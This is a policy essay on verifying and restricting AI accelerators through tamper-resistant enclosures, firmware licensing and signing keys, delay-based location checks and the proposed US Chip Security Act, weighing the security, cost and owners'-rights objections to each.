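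Enclosures are central to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed enclosing each accelerator together with a separate processor that could monitor its work and block anything a rule forbids. An AI developer could use it to prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Changing the rules would require signatures from enough of the agreed parties. In one later version, this processor would replace the server's network card, so data sent to other servers would have to pass through it.

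A tamper-respondent enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls, with a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off. If someone cut the mesh, the enclosure could discharge a capacitor into the chip and destroy it. Small security modules have used such enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard and know of no public break of any of them, though someone did break an older IBM model. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

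Accelerators are harder to enclose because of their heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts passing from a GPU through two centimetres of copper would make the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Newer chips produce up to 1,200 watts.

Sealed enclosures would also make repairs harder, because technicians couldn't open them to replace a part. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. If false alarms made one enclosure in 1,000 destroy its chip each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them a year, worth $3 million at the 2023 price.

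Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would normally pay 1% to 2% more, or $300 to $600 on a $30,000 accelerator, and perhaps 5% more if a regulation required it. They estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier AI development. Adding an enclosure to existing accelerators would be faster, though probably less secure.

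### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler to build because it probably doesn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. But it works only if someone inspects it. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to 5%, and the inspector would have to examine about 2,600 for a 95% chance.

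That suits a limit on large training runs, since ten unlocked chips can't do much. It assumes the inspector recognises tampering and accounts for every chip, including any the owner reports lost.

Ansari prefers evidence of tampering to tamper-proof hardware when the adversary is a state. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence against an adversary who wants to avoid being caught, but want the chip to disable itself if the adversary breaks the rules openly.

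The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ansari classifies adversaries mainly by their skills and money, but how well tamper evidence deters them depends more on whether they expect an inspection and fear the result.

| Adversary | Likely physical attacks | Would tamper evidence deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that accepts inspections | Altering a small number of chips | Usually, if the penalties are serious |
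| Smuggler or clandestine project | Voltage faults and bus interception, possibly silicon editing | No, because inspectors never see the chips |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | Any, including a flaw inserted during manufacture | Often, if inspectors have access to the chips |
| State openly breaking a treaty | Any, with thousands of specialists | No |

Ansari worries more about a flaw inserted during manufacture than about a state editing chips one at a time, because the flaw would affect a whole production run. It might also leave no sign of tampering on the enclosure. Inspectors would have to compare sample chips with the approved design.

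Smugglers are the most important case for export controls, and tamper evidence does almost nothing to stop them. The relevant standard would be Ansari's other one, that evasion should cost more than compliance. If voltage fault attacks really cost 4% of a chip's price, an accelerator without strong protection against them would not meet that standard.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more sceptical of putting controls on the accelerator at all. It predicts that such controls will have flaws that take a major effort to fix, possibly by replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper suggests using separate verification hardware instead, which designers could make more secure without redesigning the accelerator. This could work in a data centre that admits inspectors, but a smuggler could leave the extra hardware behind.

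## How restricted firmware reaches chips and who signs it

A manufacturer can install restricted firmware on a new accelerator before selling it. Once a customer has the chip, the manufacturer needs the customer's cooperation to install the firmware, and the regulator needs evidence that the customer cooperated.

### New chips

Petrie proposes that the manufacturer load the restricted firmware at the factory and set rollback protection so that older firmware cannot run. In the earlier example, the chip would ship with release 12 and a minimum version of 5. The factory could test this by trying to start release 11, which has no usage limit, and confirming that the chip refuses it.

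On an H100, raising the minimum firmware version that the chip accepts matters more than loading the new firmware. If the restriction were in GSP-RM, the management firmware that the host computer supplies, only a minimum version that covers GSP-RM would prevent the host from loading an old copy.

Installing restricted firmware at the factory leaves every older chip unrestricted. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled each year, older chips would provide half of that power after one year and an eighth after three. But a buyer who wanted 10,000 unrestricted H100s could still look for them second-hand.

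### Updating a chip already sold

In the field, the same result takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer signs a package containing release 12 and publishes it.
2. The owner downloads the package, stops the GPU's work and installs it.
3. The owner restarts the machine, and the chip checks the signature and starts release 12.
4. The chip raises its minimum version from 4 to 5.
5. The chip sends the regulator a signed report showing that the minimum is now 5.

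NVIDIA and its customers already carry out the first three steps for ordinary updates. The DGX H100 is an NVIDIA server with eight H100s on a GPU tray. The firmware file for that tray has "prod-signed" in its name, and an administrator can upload it through the server's management controller, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. NVIDIA (2024) tells administrators to stop all GPU activity before updating, because even running the standard GPU status command can prevent the update. The new GPU firmware takes effect after a power cycle. New firmware for the separate security chips takes effect only after someone cuts the mains power to the whole server, as NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains.

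There is much less public evidence about the fourth step. On NVIDIA's vehicle chips, installing firmware does not by itself raise the minimum accepted version, which is a separate step that is off by default. The DGX may be similar. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* includes a procedure called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", which suggests that at least some components still accept older firmware after an update. The security chip in a related product, a tray of NVLink switches, has a command named "SetIrreversibleConfig", and the setting is off in the manual's sample output. An administrator may therefore have to allow permanent changes before the chip will make any.

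According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company's diagnostic process can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel on certain Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, so that the customer doesn't have to return the board. Some Hopper fuses can therefore change after the GPU leaves the factory. The advisory doesn't establish that ordinary firmware can program the fuses that set the minimum firmware version, or that any of those fuses are spare.

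### Proof that old firmware no longer runs

Suppose the regulator receives a report showing only that the chip is running release 12. Even if the report is true, an hour later the owner could reinstall release 11, which does not check for a licence. The regulator would need a new report every hour to be confident that the chip was still running release 12, and the owner could stop sending them.

The minimum can't fall, so once a chip reports a minimum of 5, it will never run release 11, barring a physical attack or a flaw in release 12 itself. The regulator still needs a list of the owner's chips, because an owner with 1,000 accelerators could update 900, send accurate reports for those, and never mention the other 100.

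NVIDIA's current GPU attestation doesn't appear to prove a GPU's minimum firmware version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the attestation software's results, which include the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled, but not the minimum firmware version. The software derives these results from a longer report signed by the GPU, so the minimum could be among the report's 64 measurements. But NVIDIA's reference files give those measurements generic, numbered names, and an outsider can't tell what each one represents. Petrie hoped the manufacturer could add the minimum as another field if the report lacked it.

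According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the signed report from a ConnectX-8 network card now includes three minimum security versions, one for the network firmware and two for a component called the PSC. The slot for these numbers was empty in an earlier version of the report format. NVIDIA leaves them out of the reference file that customers compare reports against, so each customer has to decide what minimum to require. Leaving them out makes sense because two cards with identical firmware can have different minimums.

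The card's report also shows whether anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset. A regulator would want to know this about a GPU too, since genuinely signed debug firmware might lack the restriction. Backup copies of firmware also matter, because an old one can prevent the minimum allowed version from being raised. On NVLink switch trays, each component with a security chip has two flash memories, and NVIDIA includes the contents of both in the attestation.

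If a chip's report has no field for the minimum release, an inspector could visit and try to start release 11 on a random sample of chips. If 1% of a large fleet still accepted it, testing 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Alternatively, the manufacturer could make release 12 raise the minimum before it lets the chip produce any report. A genuine report from release 12 would then prove that the minimum had gone up. This works only if release 12 controls the code that signs reports, and on Hopper a separate processor may do the signing.

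The regulator would also have to allow for attestation failures not caused by tampering. The memory repairs changed the measurements that Hopper GPUs report, and NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs with some drivers could fail attestation. A regulator that refused licences after every failed report would have shut down any that failed.

### Updating a large or isolated data centre

NVIDIA says that updating the GPU tray to release 25.12.2 of the DGX firmware takes 12 minutes and 4 seconds on a DGX H100 and 12 minutes and 41 seconds on the newer DGX H200. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists 11 minutes and 11 seconds for the July 2026 release. Updating the motherboard takes longer, from 35 to 85 minutes for release 25.12.2, but a restriction on the GPUs might not require motherboard changes.

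An operator with 100,000 H100s in DGX servers would have 12,500 trays to update. At 12 minutes per tray, updating them one at a time would take about 105 days, and updating 100 at once would take about 25 hours. The fleet would lose about 20,000 GPU-hours (12 minutes per chip), plus restart time. This is trivial compared with the losses from a bad release, so most of the delay would probably come from testing the firmware and waiting for long training runs to finish.

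Many H100s are in servers from companies other than NVIDIA. Dell, for example, tells its customers to get GPU firmware from its support site. NVIDIA would have to persuade each of these companies to publish the restricted package.

A data centre with no internet connection can still install the update. Someone downloads the package elsewhere, checks it for malware and carries it in on a drive. The management network that installs it can be entirely local, and the chip can check the signature itself.

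Proving that the minimum went up takes another exchange, in which the regulator sends a random number for each chip, the operator carries the numbers in and the signed reports out, and the regulator checks the reports. The operator could bring back the first batch of licences on the next trip. Petrie suggests that owners of isolated chips collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. This would be slow but workable for a site that rarely restarts its chips and can store several licences.

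### Getting owners to update

Petrie would prefer a law that requires owners to install the restricted firmware. A government can enforce such a law against a company with offices and assets in its country, but the law does little about chips that have already left.

Petrie also suggests making the update a condition of the warranty. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year, a replacement costs $30,000, and an owner can rent a chip out for $2 an hour. The warranty is then worth about $1,500 per chip per year, compared with about $17,500 in rental income. Under these assumptions, an owner who expects to receive every licence would install the update to keep the warranty, but one who expects a refusal would give up the warranty rather than risk the rental income.

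The ability to buy more chips is probably a stronger incentive for large companies. Petrie would let owners keep their "presumption of approval", the US government's policy of normally granting export licences for chips sold to them, only if they updated their firmware. This would give a cloud company that replaces its accelerators every few years a strong reason to update, though it would not influence companies already barred from buying.

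The manufacturer could also bundle the restriction with fixes that owners want. One release for NVIDIA's Blackwell servers fixed a fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous running, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. Most operators would want that fix, though one avoiding a restriction could probably restart the GPUs every month instead. H100 owners may lose little by skipping updates. NVIDIA lists the same VBIOS version in its December 2025 and July 2026 packages, so an owner who skipped the updates between them would have missed no improvement to that firmware. Bundling may also lead owners who suspect that security updates contain restrictions to delay all of them, leaving their servers open to intruders.

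Software compatibility is a slower way to get restricted firmware onto chips. NVIDIA already publishes a list of the firmware and driver combinations it supports for its Secure AI features, and it could make future drivers incompatible with unrestricted firmware. Owners who wanted the latest AI software would eventually have to install the restricted firmware. But the old driver would still work with the old firmware, and a capable engineering team could train models on that setup for years.

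These incentives may not work on a smuggler. Smuggled chips are unlikely to have a usable warranty, front companies can buy the next batch, and the smuggler's customers can keep using old software. For these chips, the restriction has to be in place before they leave the factory, or at least before the last owner who obeys the rules gives them up.

Later updates are easier to enforce than the first, because once a chip needs licences, the regulator can refuse the next licence until the chip reports a higher minimum version. CNAS's proposed security module would apply a similar rule to future chips.

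### How long development would take

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that firmware for existing chips would take three months for a proof of concept and 12 months for deployment. CNAS's longer estimate from that January, 18 months to four years, was for hardware that can resist tampering.

Petrie expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years, so the two sources largely agree. Petrie also proposed using the same licence format for both versions, so the regulator would have to build its approval system only once.

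Petrie's 12-month estimate ended in April 2025, and CNAS's range runs from July 2025 to January 2028. The estimates remain untested because no manufacturer has said that it started work on licensing firmware for an AI accelerator, and none appears to have announced any. The closest commercial step came in December 2025, when NVIDIA announced software that customers can choose to install to monitor their GPUs, including their location. NVIDIA says the software can't change how a GPU operates.

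The three-month estimate seems plausible for a company that knows its own hardware, because the licence check is short. It seems much less likely that the company could take only a year to update the chips it has already sold. Microsoft's boot manager revocation was still optional after three years, even though its customers wanted protection from malware.

To give manufacturers an incentive to add specified security features, CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department promise access to export markets to those that do. The department could, for example, agree not to extend export controls to more countries. This would cost the government no money, but manufacturers would risk their research budgets only if they believed the promise would outlast the current administration.

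### Who controls the keys

In this scheme, the regulator signs licences with one key and the manufacturer signs firmware with another. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could sign a release that contains a different public key and issue its own licences, or sign a release that has no licence check.

Petrie doesn't want manufacturers to decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest. Refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity, for example. Manufacturers could still deliver licences from their existing servers after the regulator had signed them, since they could then delay a licence but not forge one.

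| Arrangement | Who can grant a licence | Who can refuse one | Who can alter the rule | Which leak defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer holds both keys | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Either of the manufacturer's keys |
| Regulator signs licences, manufacturer signs firmware | Regulator | Regulator | Manufacturer | Either key |
| Two of three regulators sign each licence, manufacturer signs firmware | Any two regulators | Any two regulators | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's key, or two regulators' keys |
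| Two of three regulators also have to sign firmware | Any two regulators | Any two regulators | Manufacturer and two regulators together | Two regulators' licence keys |

Joint control, the last arrangement in the table, is the only one that binds the manufacturer. It would also let the regulators delay an urgent security fix. On existing chips it would depend partly on NVIDIA honoring the arrangement, because the FSP, the H100's security processor, accepts firmware that only NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA could add a check for the regulators' signatures to the next stage of firmware, but it could also sign a version of that stage without the check. Joint control would be secure only on new chips that require all the signatures at every stage, starting with the boot ROM.

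Petrie raises the possibility of requiring several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, to sign each licence. The chip would hold all their public keys and check signatures until it had found enough valid ones. Suppose each regulator independently has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over the life of the scheme, and a 5% chance of being unable to sign on any given day.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge licences | Chance that no licence can be issued that day |
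|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from all three regulators protects best against key theft, but it lets any one of them stop every chip. Requiring any two of the three is better than relying on a single regulator on both counts. These figures depend on the regulators being independent. If all three bought the same signing equipment, for example, a single flaw could expose every key.

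### Stolen keys

Companies usually keep valuable signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. The manufacturer signs only a few firmware releases a year, so it can keep its firmware key offline and require several employees to approve each use. The licence key is harder to protect because the regulator might sign thousands of licences a day, and the signing device would probably have to stay connected to other computers. An intruder who controlled those computers could get false licences signed without extracting the key. A daily limit on signatures in the module and a separate record of approvals would reduce the damage.

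A thief with the regulator's key could forge licences until the manufacturer released firmware with a new public key and chips raised their minimum version. If the thief had the firmware key instead, they could remove the licence check. Petrie notes that an employee could do the same damage by hiding a bypass in a release, which the manufacturer might sign without noticing. Petrie therefore wants reviewers independent of the manufacturer to examine the design, and researchers to be rewarded for reporting flaws.

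Firmware signing keys have leaked before. In spring 2023, a ransomware gang called Money Message broke into the Taiwanese PC maker MSI and later published stolen files. In those files, the security firm Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, as well as keys for 116 products that used Boot Guard, Intel's version of verified boot.

The Boot Guard keys were harder to replace. The PC maker records a hash of its key in fuses before selling the machine and can't change the fuses afterwards. MSI could use new keys in future models, but it couldn't make the hardware in existing PCs reject firmware signed with the stolen ones. It advised customers to download firmware only from its official website. This helps PC owners who want to avoid malware, but an owner who wanted to remove an accelerator's restrictions would seek out the forged firmware.

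A leaked NVIDIA signing key could affect many more valuable machines, depending on how many chips share a key, which NVIDIA hasn't disclosed. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and used the stolen data to press it to remove a firmware restriction, the cryptocurrency mining limiter on its gaming GPUs. The files the group published included two expired certificates for signing Windows drivers, which other criminals soon used to sign malware. Nobody has publicly reported finding a GPU firmware key among those files.

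## What laws require and what vendors and buyers object to

As of 4 December 2026, no US law in force appeared to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, but Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act. The Act would require a way to check whether advanced chips sold abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. It would not make a chip stop working, so it would require much less than offline licensing does.

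### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman said the country needed confidence that exported chips wouldn't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

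Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill, the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). On 3 December, negotiators got the last senator's approval they needed to include the act in the final package (Eastland, 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Congress still had to vote on it.

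Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations, so the wording from June is probably a good guide. That text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. It lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
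- regular declarations by a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
- "ping-based" checks, in which a chip answers a message from a server at a known place
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't been diverted

Only the ping-based check needs anything from the chip. Commerce could choose inspections and declarations, and no manufacturer would have to change its firmware.

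Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an operator could move evidence away before the inspectors arrive. The June text keeps the word "periodic" and loosens the main requirement. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as Commerce recommends, so the department could recommend weak verification if it didn't want to burden exporters.

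The requirement covers data-centre AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not chips in the United States. It doesn't seem to cover H100s that a foreign company already has and keeps, but it might cover them if the company sells them to a neighbour.

### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also does not direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

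This clause prevents Commerce from claiming that the Act orders it to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't ban kill switches. Another clause leaves the department's existing export-control powers unchanged. Whether those powers would support a shutdown requirement is a separate legal question.

| Requirement | In the June text | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections or company declarations | Optional | An identity number that an inspector can read |
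| Signed answers to location checks | Optional | A device secret in secure storage, with verified boot and rollback protection for any firmware that can use it |
| Halting outside a permitted area | Not required | All three protections and a reliable shut-off |
| Halting when a licence expires | Not required | All three protections, a reliable shut-off and a record of used licences |

For a location check, the three protections mainly keep one chip from answering for another by stopping modified or outdated firmware from misusing or exposing the chip's secret key.

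Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). That is much closer to Petrie's proposal. The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to assess stronger mechanisms, including the cost of tampering with them on a large scale, within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. Commerce could then require the mechanisms it considers appropriate, though the clause on kill switches applies to these as well.

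The US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in November 2026 to require a licence for sending advanced accelerators to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them (eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*). On 17 November the department also announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Press accounts describe restrictions on who may receive or rent the chips, but none mentions a mandatory on-chip mechanism.

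### How a delay-based check works

Software can report a false location for a chip, and an internet address is easy to disguise. A delay-based check relies instead on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed.

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and returns the signature.
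3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time.
5. It repeats the check and keeps the shortest time, since network congestion only adds delay.

If T is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies:

d ≤ v × T ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second. A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because a radio link through the air can be faster than fibre.

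A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 ms can't be in mainland China, because it must be within 1,500 km even if the signal travels at the speed of light, and even the island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because the Chinese border is only about 130 km from the city. To rule out China from there, the round trip would have to take less than 0.9 ms. A regulator with several servers can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

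An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract its key and use it to sign replies from a device in Singapore. Forwarding the messages to Shenzhen wouldn't work, because the extra distance would lengthen the measured delay.

Slow signing weakens the limit a server can place on a chip's distance. If the chip takes 20 ms to sign and the signals take 10 ms, the server measures 30 ms and can conclude only that the chip is within 4,500 km. The server could subtract the expected signing time, but a chip that signed faster could then be farther away than the server calculated. A better design would have the chip choose a secret number in advance, answer the timed challenge with a very quick calculation, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

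The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a delay-based system would cost under $1 million, about the price of 33 H100s at $30,000 each. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also found ping-based checks to be the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)). In most places, that is enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building or the user.

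A smuggled chip can also stay offline. The regulator would learn that it had stopped responding, but the chip would continue to compute. Someone would have to investigate whether it had been stolen, broken or switched off, and a million dollars wouldn't pay for many of those investigations.

### NVIDIA's location software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put it in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

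NVIDIA's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is stronger evidence. The company announced this optional monitoring software in December 2025. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects readings without changing any settings and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers cryptographic attestation only on the last two. It estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls*, 2026).

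On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push*). The software will help them show US auditors which GPUs they have and where. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA hasn't given a start date or said what will happen to customers who refuse.

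The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers. NVIDIA hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. On an H100, where the software has no attestation, an owner might be able to alter the program or feed it false readings. A signed challenge handled by the GPU's own security processor would be harder to fake.

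### Kill switches and back doors

NVIDIA has objected much more strongly to disabling chips than to locating them. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. It also rejected comparisons with the remote-wipe feature on phones, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

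NVIDIA pointed to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypted phones. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen to calls with legal permission. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and still use the encryption. The scheme had created a dangerous store of keys and did not reliably give the government access to calls.

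Supporters of on-chip controls reply that NVIDIA already has the power it warns about, because it can sign firmware that would stop any H100 that installed it. A licence check needs no backdoor, since the chip only reads a file that its owner supplies. The manufacturer could publish the code so that anyone could confirm that it only checks the licence and counts.

This answers the objection to secret access, but a licence could still add new risks. NVIDIA's current power over a chip depends on the owner installing an update, which a cautious owner can delay. A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless someone else renews it in time. The regulator's licence key is also a new target for attackers.

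NVIDIA's new tracking requirement doesn't contradict its position on back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's earlier assurance alongside the requirement: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Fleet Intelligence isn't secret, and it only collects data. But some customers must now use it, so NVIDIA can less easily defend it by pointing to customers' consent.

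### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that the chip had a back door, and the regulator doesn't appear to have published evidence of one.

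The concern is reasonable even if the H20 contains nothing of the kind. Verified boot lets NVIDIA decide which firmware the chip runs, and NVIDIA has to obey US law. A Chinese company that depends on NVIDIA's accelerators is therefore trusting both NVIDIA and the US government, and a bill in Congress can change how justified that trust is.

If NVIDIA published its firmware source code and outsiders could build an identical file from it, a buyer could compare that file's hash with the one in the chip's attestation report. The buyer could also refuse later updates that had not been through the same inspection. These checks would be good evidence that the firmware has no hidden switch, but not that the silicon has none.

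If the published code lets an American regulator stop a chip by withholding a licence, an audit would only confirm Beijing's concern. Requiring several countries to sign might reassure an ally, but China would probably want a veto, and the United States could hardly grant one in a scheme meant to keep chips out of China.

### Abuse by a government

A government that could refuse licences to smugglers could use the same technology to refuse them to a foreign company during a trade dispute, or to a cloud provider that hosts its critics. Even location reporting gathers sensitive information. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, which would in effect show where other countries' computing capacity is.

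Supporters propose narrow rules that outsiders can audit. A law could list the permitted reasons for refusing a licence, require the regulator to publish each refusal and give the owner a right to appeal. The firmware could also be designed so that it cannot report what the chip is computing. These limits would make abuse more visible and probably less common.

Appeals work badly when licences are short. If an appeal takes six months and a licence lasts 18 days, an innocent owner loses more than five months of computing before winning. Renewing licences during the appeal would protect that owner, but it would also let a smuggler keep computing for six months. The legislature can also add to the list of permitted reasons for refusal. Inspecting the firmware can't show whether a refusal is fair, because the same code enforces fair and unfair refusals.

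### Accidental or hostile shutdown

In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for O2, a British phone company with about 32 million users, for most of a day. An accelerator with a legitimate owner could lose its licence in the same way if someone failed to renew a file in time.

Suppose a regulator's licensing system fails completely, and 100,000 accelerators have 18-day licences that started on different days. If no chip has a spare licence, about 5,500 will stop on the first day, and all of them within 18 days. If every licence started on the same day, the whole fleet could stop within hours. One spare licence for each chip would give the regulator at least 18 days to repair the system, but it would also let a banned customer keep using its chips for an extra 18 days.

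A hostile shutdown would be slower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. In an offline scheme, the chip has no "off" command for an attacker to send. A thief with the licence key could only grant more computing. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the reserves ran out, destroy the stored licences, or steal the firmware key and get owners to install a harmful update, a danger that already exists.

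So the reply is fairly good against a sudden attack, provided that chips hold reserves, but weaker against ordinary mistakes, which become more likely with more renewals. Location checks carry little of this risk. If a landmark server fails, the regulator temporarily cannot check where some chips are, but the chips keep working.

### Sales lost to rivals

A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), compares the Chip Security Act with a 1998 vote he regrets, in which Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US rules. He fears that AI customers will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

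The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's growth is poor evidence about location checks, because the Act wasn't in force. NVIDIA's revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard. Export bans and China's own policies explain this better than location checks do. The Act would mostly affect buyers in other countries, and most of them seem unlikely to give up NVIDIA's chips and software to avoid a location check.

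Supporters also argue that tracking could increase sales. One draft of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee, suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such changes, but they aren't guaranteed. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness. *Action Alert* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, presents the Act as a bipartisan measure against smuggling.

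The objection is much stronger against an expiring licence. A government buying accelerators for its hospitals or its army might accept chips that send a signed message about their location, but still refuse chips whose licence a foreign regulator could let lapse, even if it could audit the code. A rival vendor could then win the sale with a somewhat slower chip that needs no licence.

### Owners' rights

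Someone who pays $30,000 for an accelerator normally expects to decide how to use it, how long to keep it and whom to sell it to. An expiring licence makes the purchase more like a lease that the regulator can end. It also lowers the resale price, because the next buyer can't be sure of getting licences.

Sony's PlayStation 3 shows what can happen when a manufacturer changes a product after selling it. The console could originally run Linux, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 consoles. In 2010 Sony removed the feature through a firmware update. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online services and to new games. Sony later agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit by owners.

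Supporters can point out that buyers of export-controlled goods already accept limits on resale and use. This is a reasonable answer for new chips as long as the manufacturer discloses the licence before the sale and the price reflects it, because customers who dislike the terms can buy something else.

It doesn't work for chips already sold without those terms. NVIDIA could technically use its existing signing key to add a restriction, but having the key doesn't give NVIDIA or a regulator the right to reduce the value of someone else's property. An owner who bought 10,000 H100s for $300 million and then lost the use of them would have a strong case for compensation, whatever a court decided. A location check takes away much less, since the owner can still use every chip.
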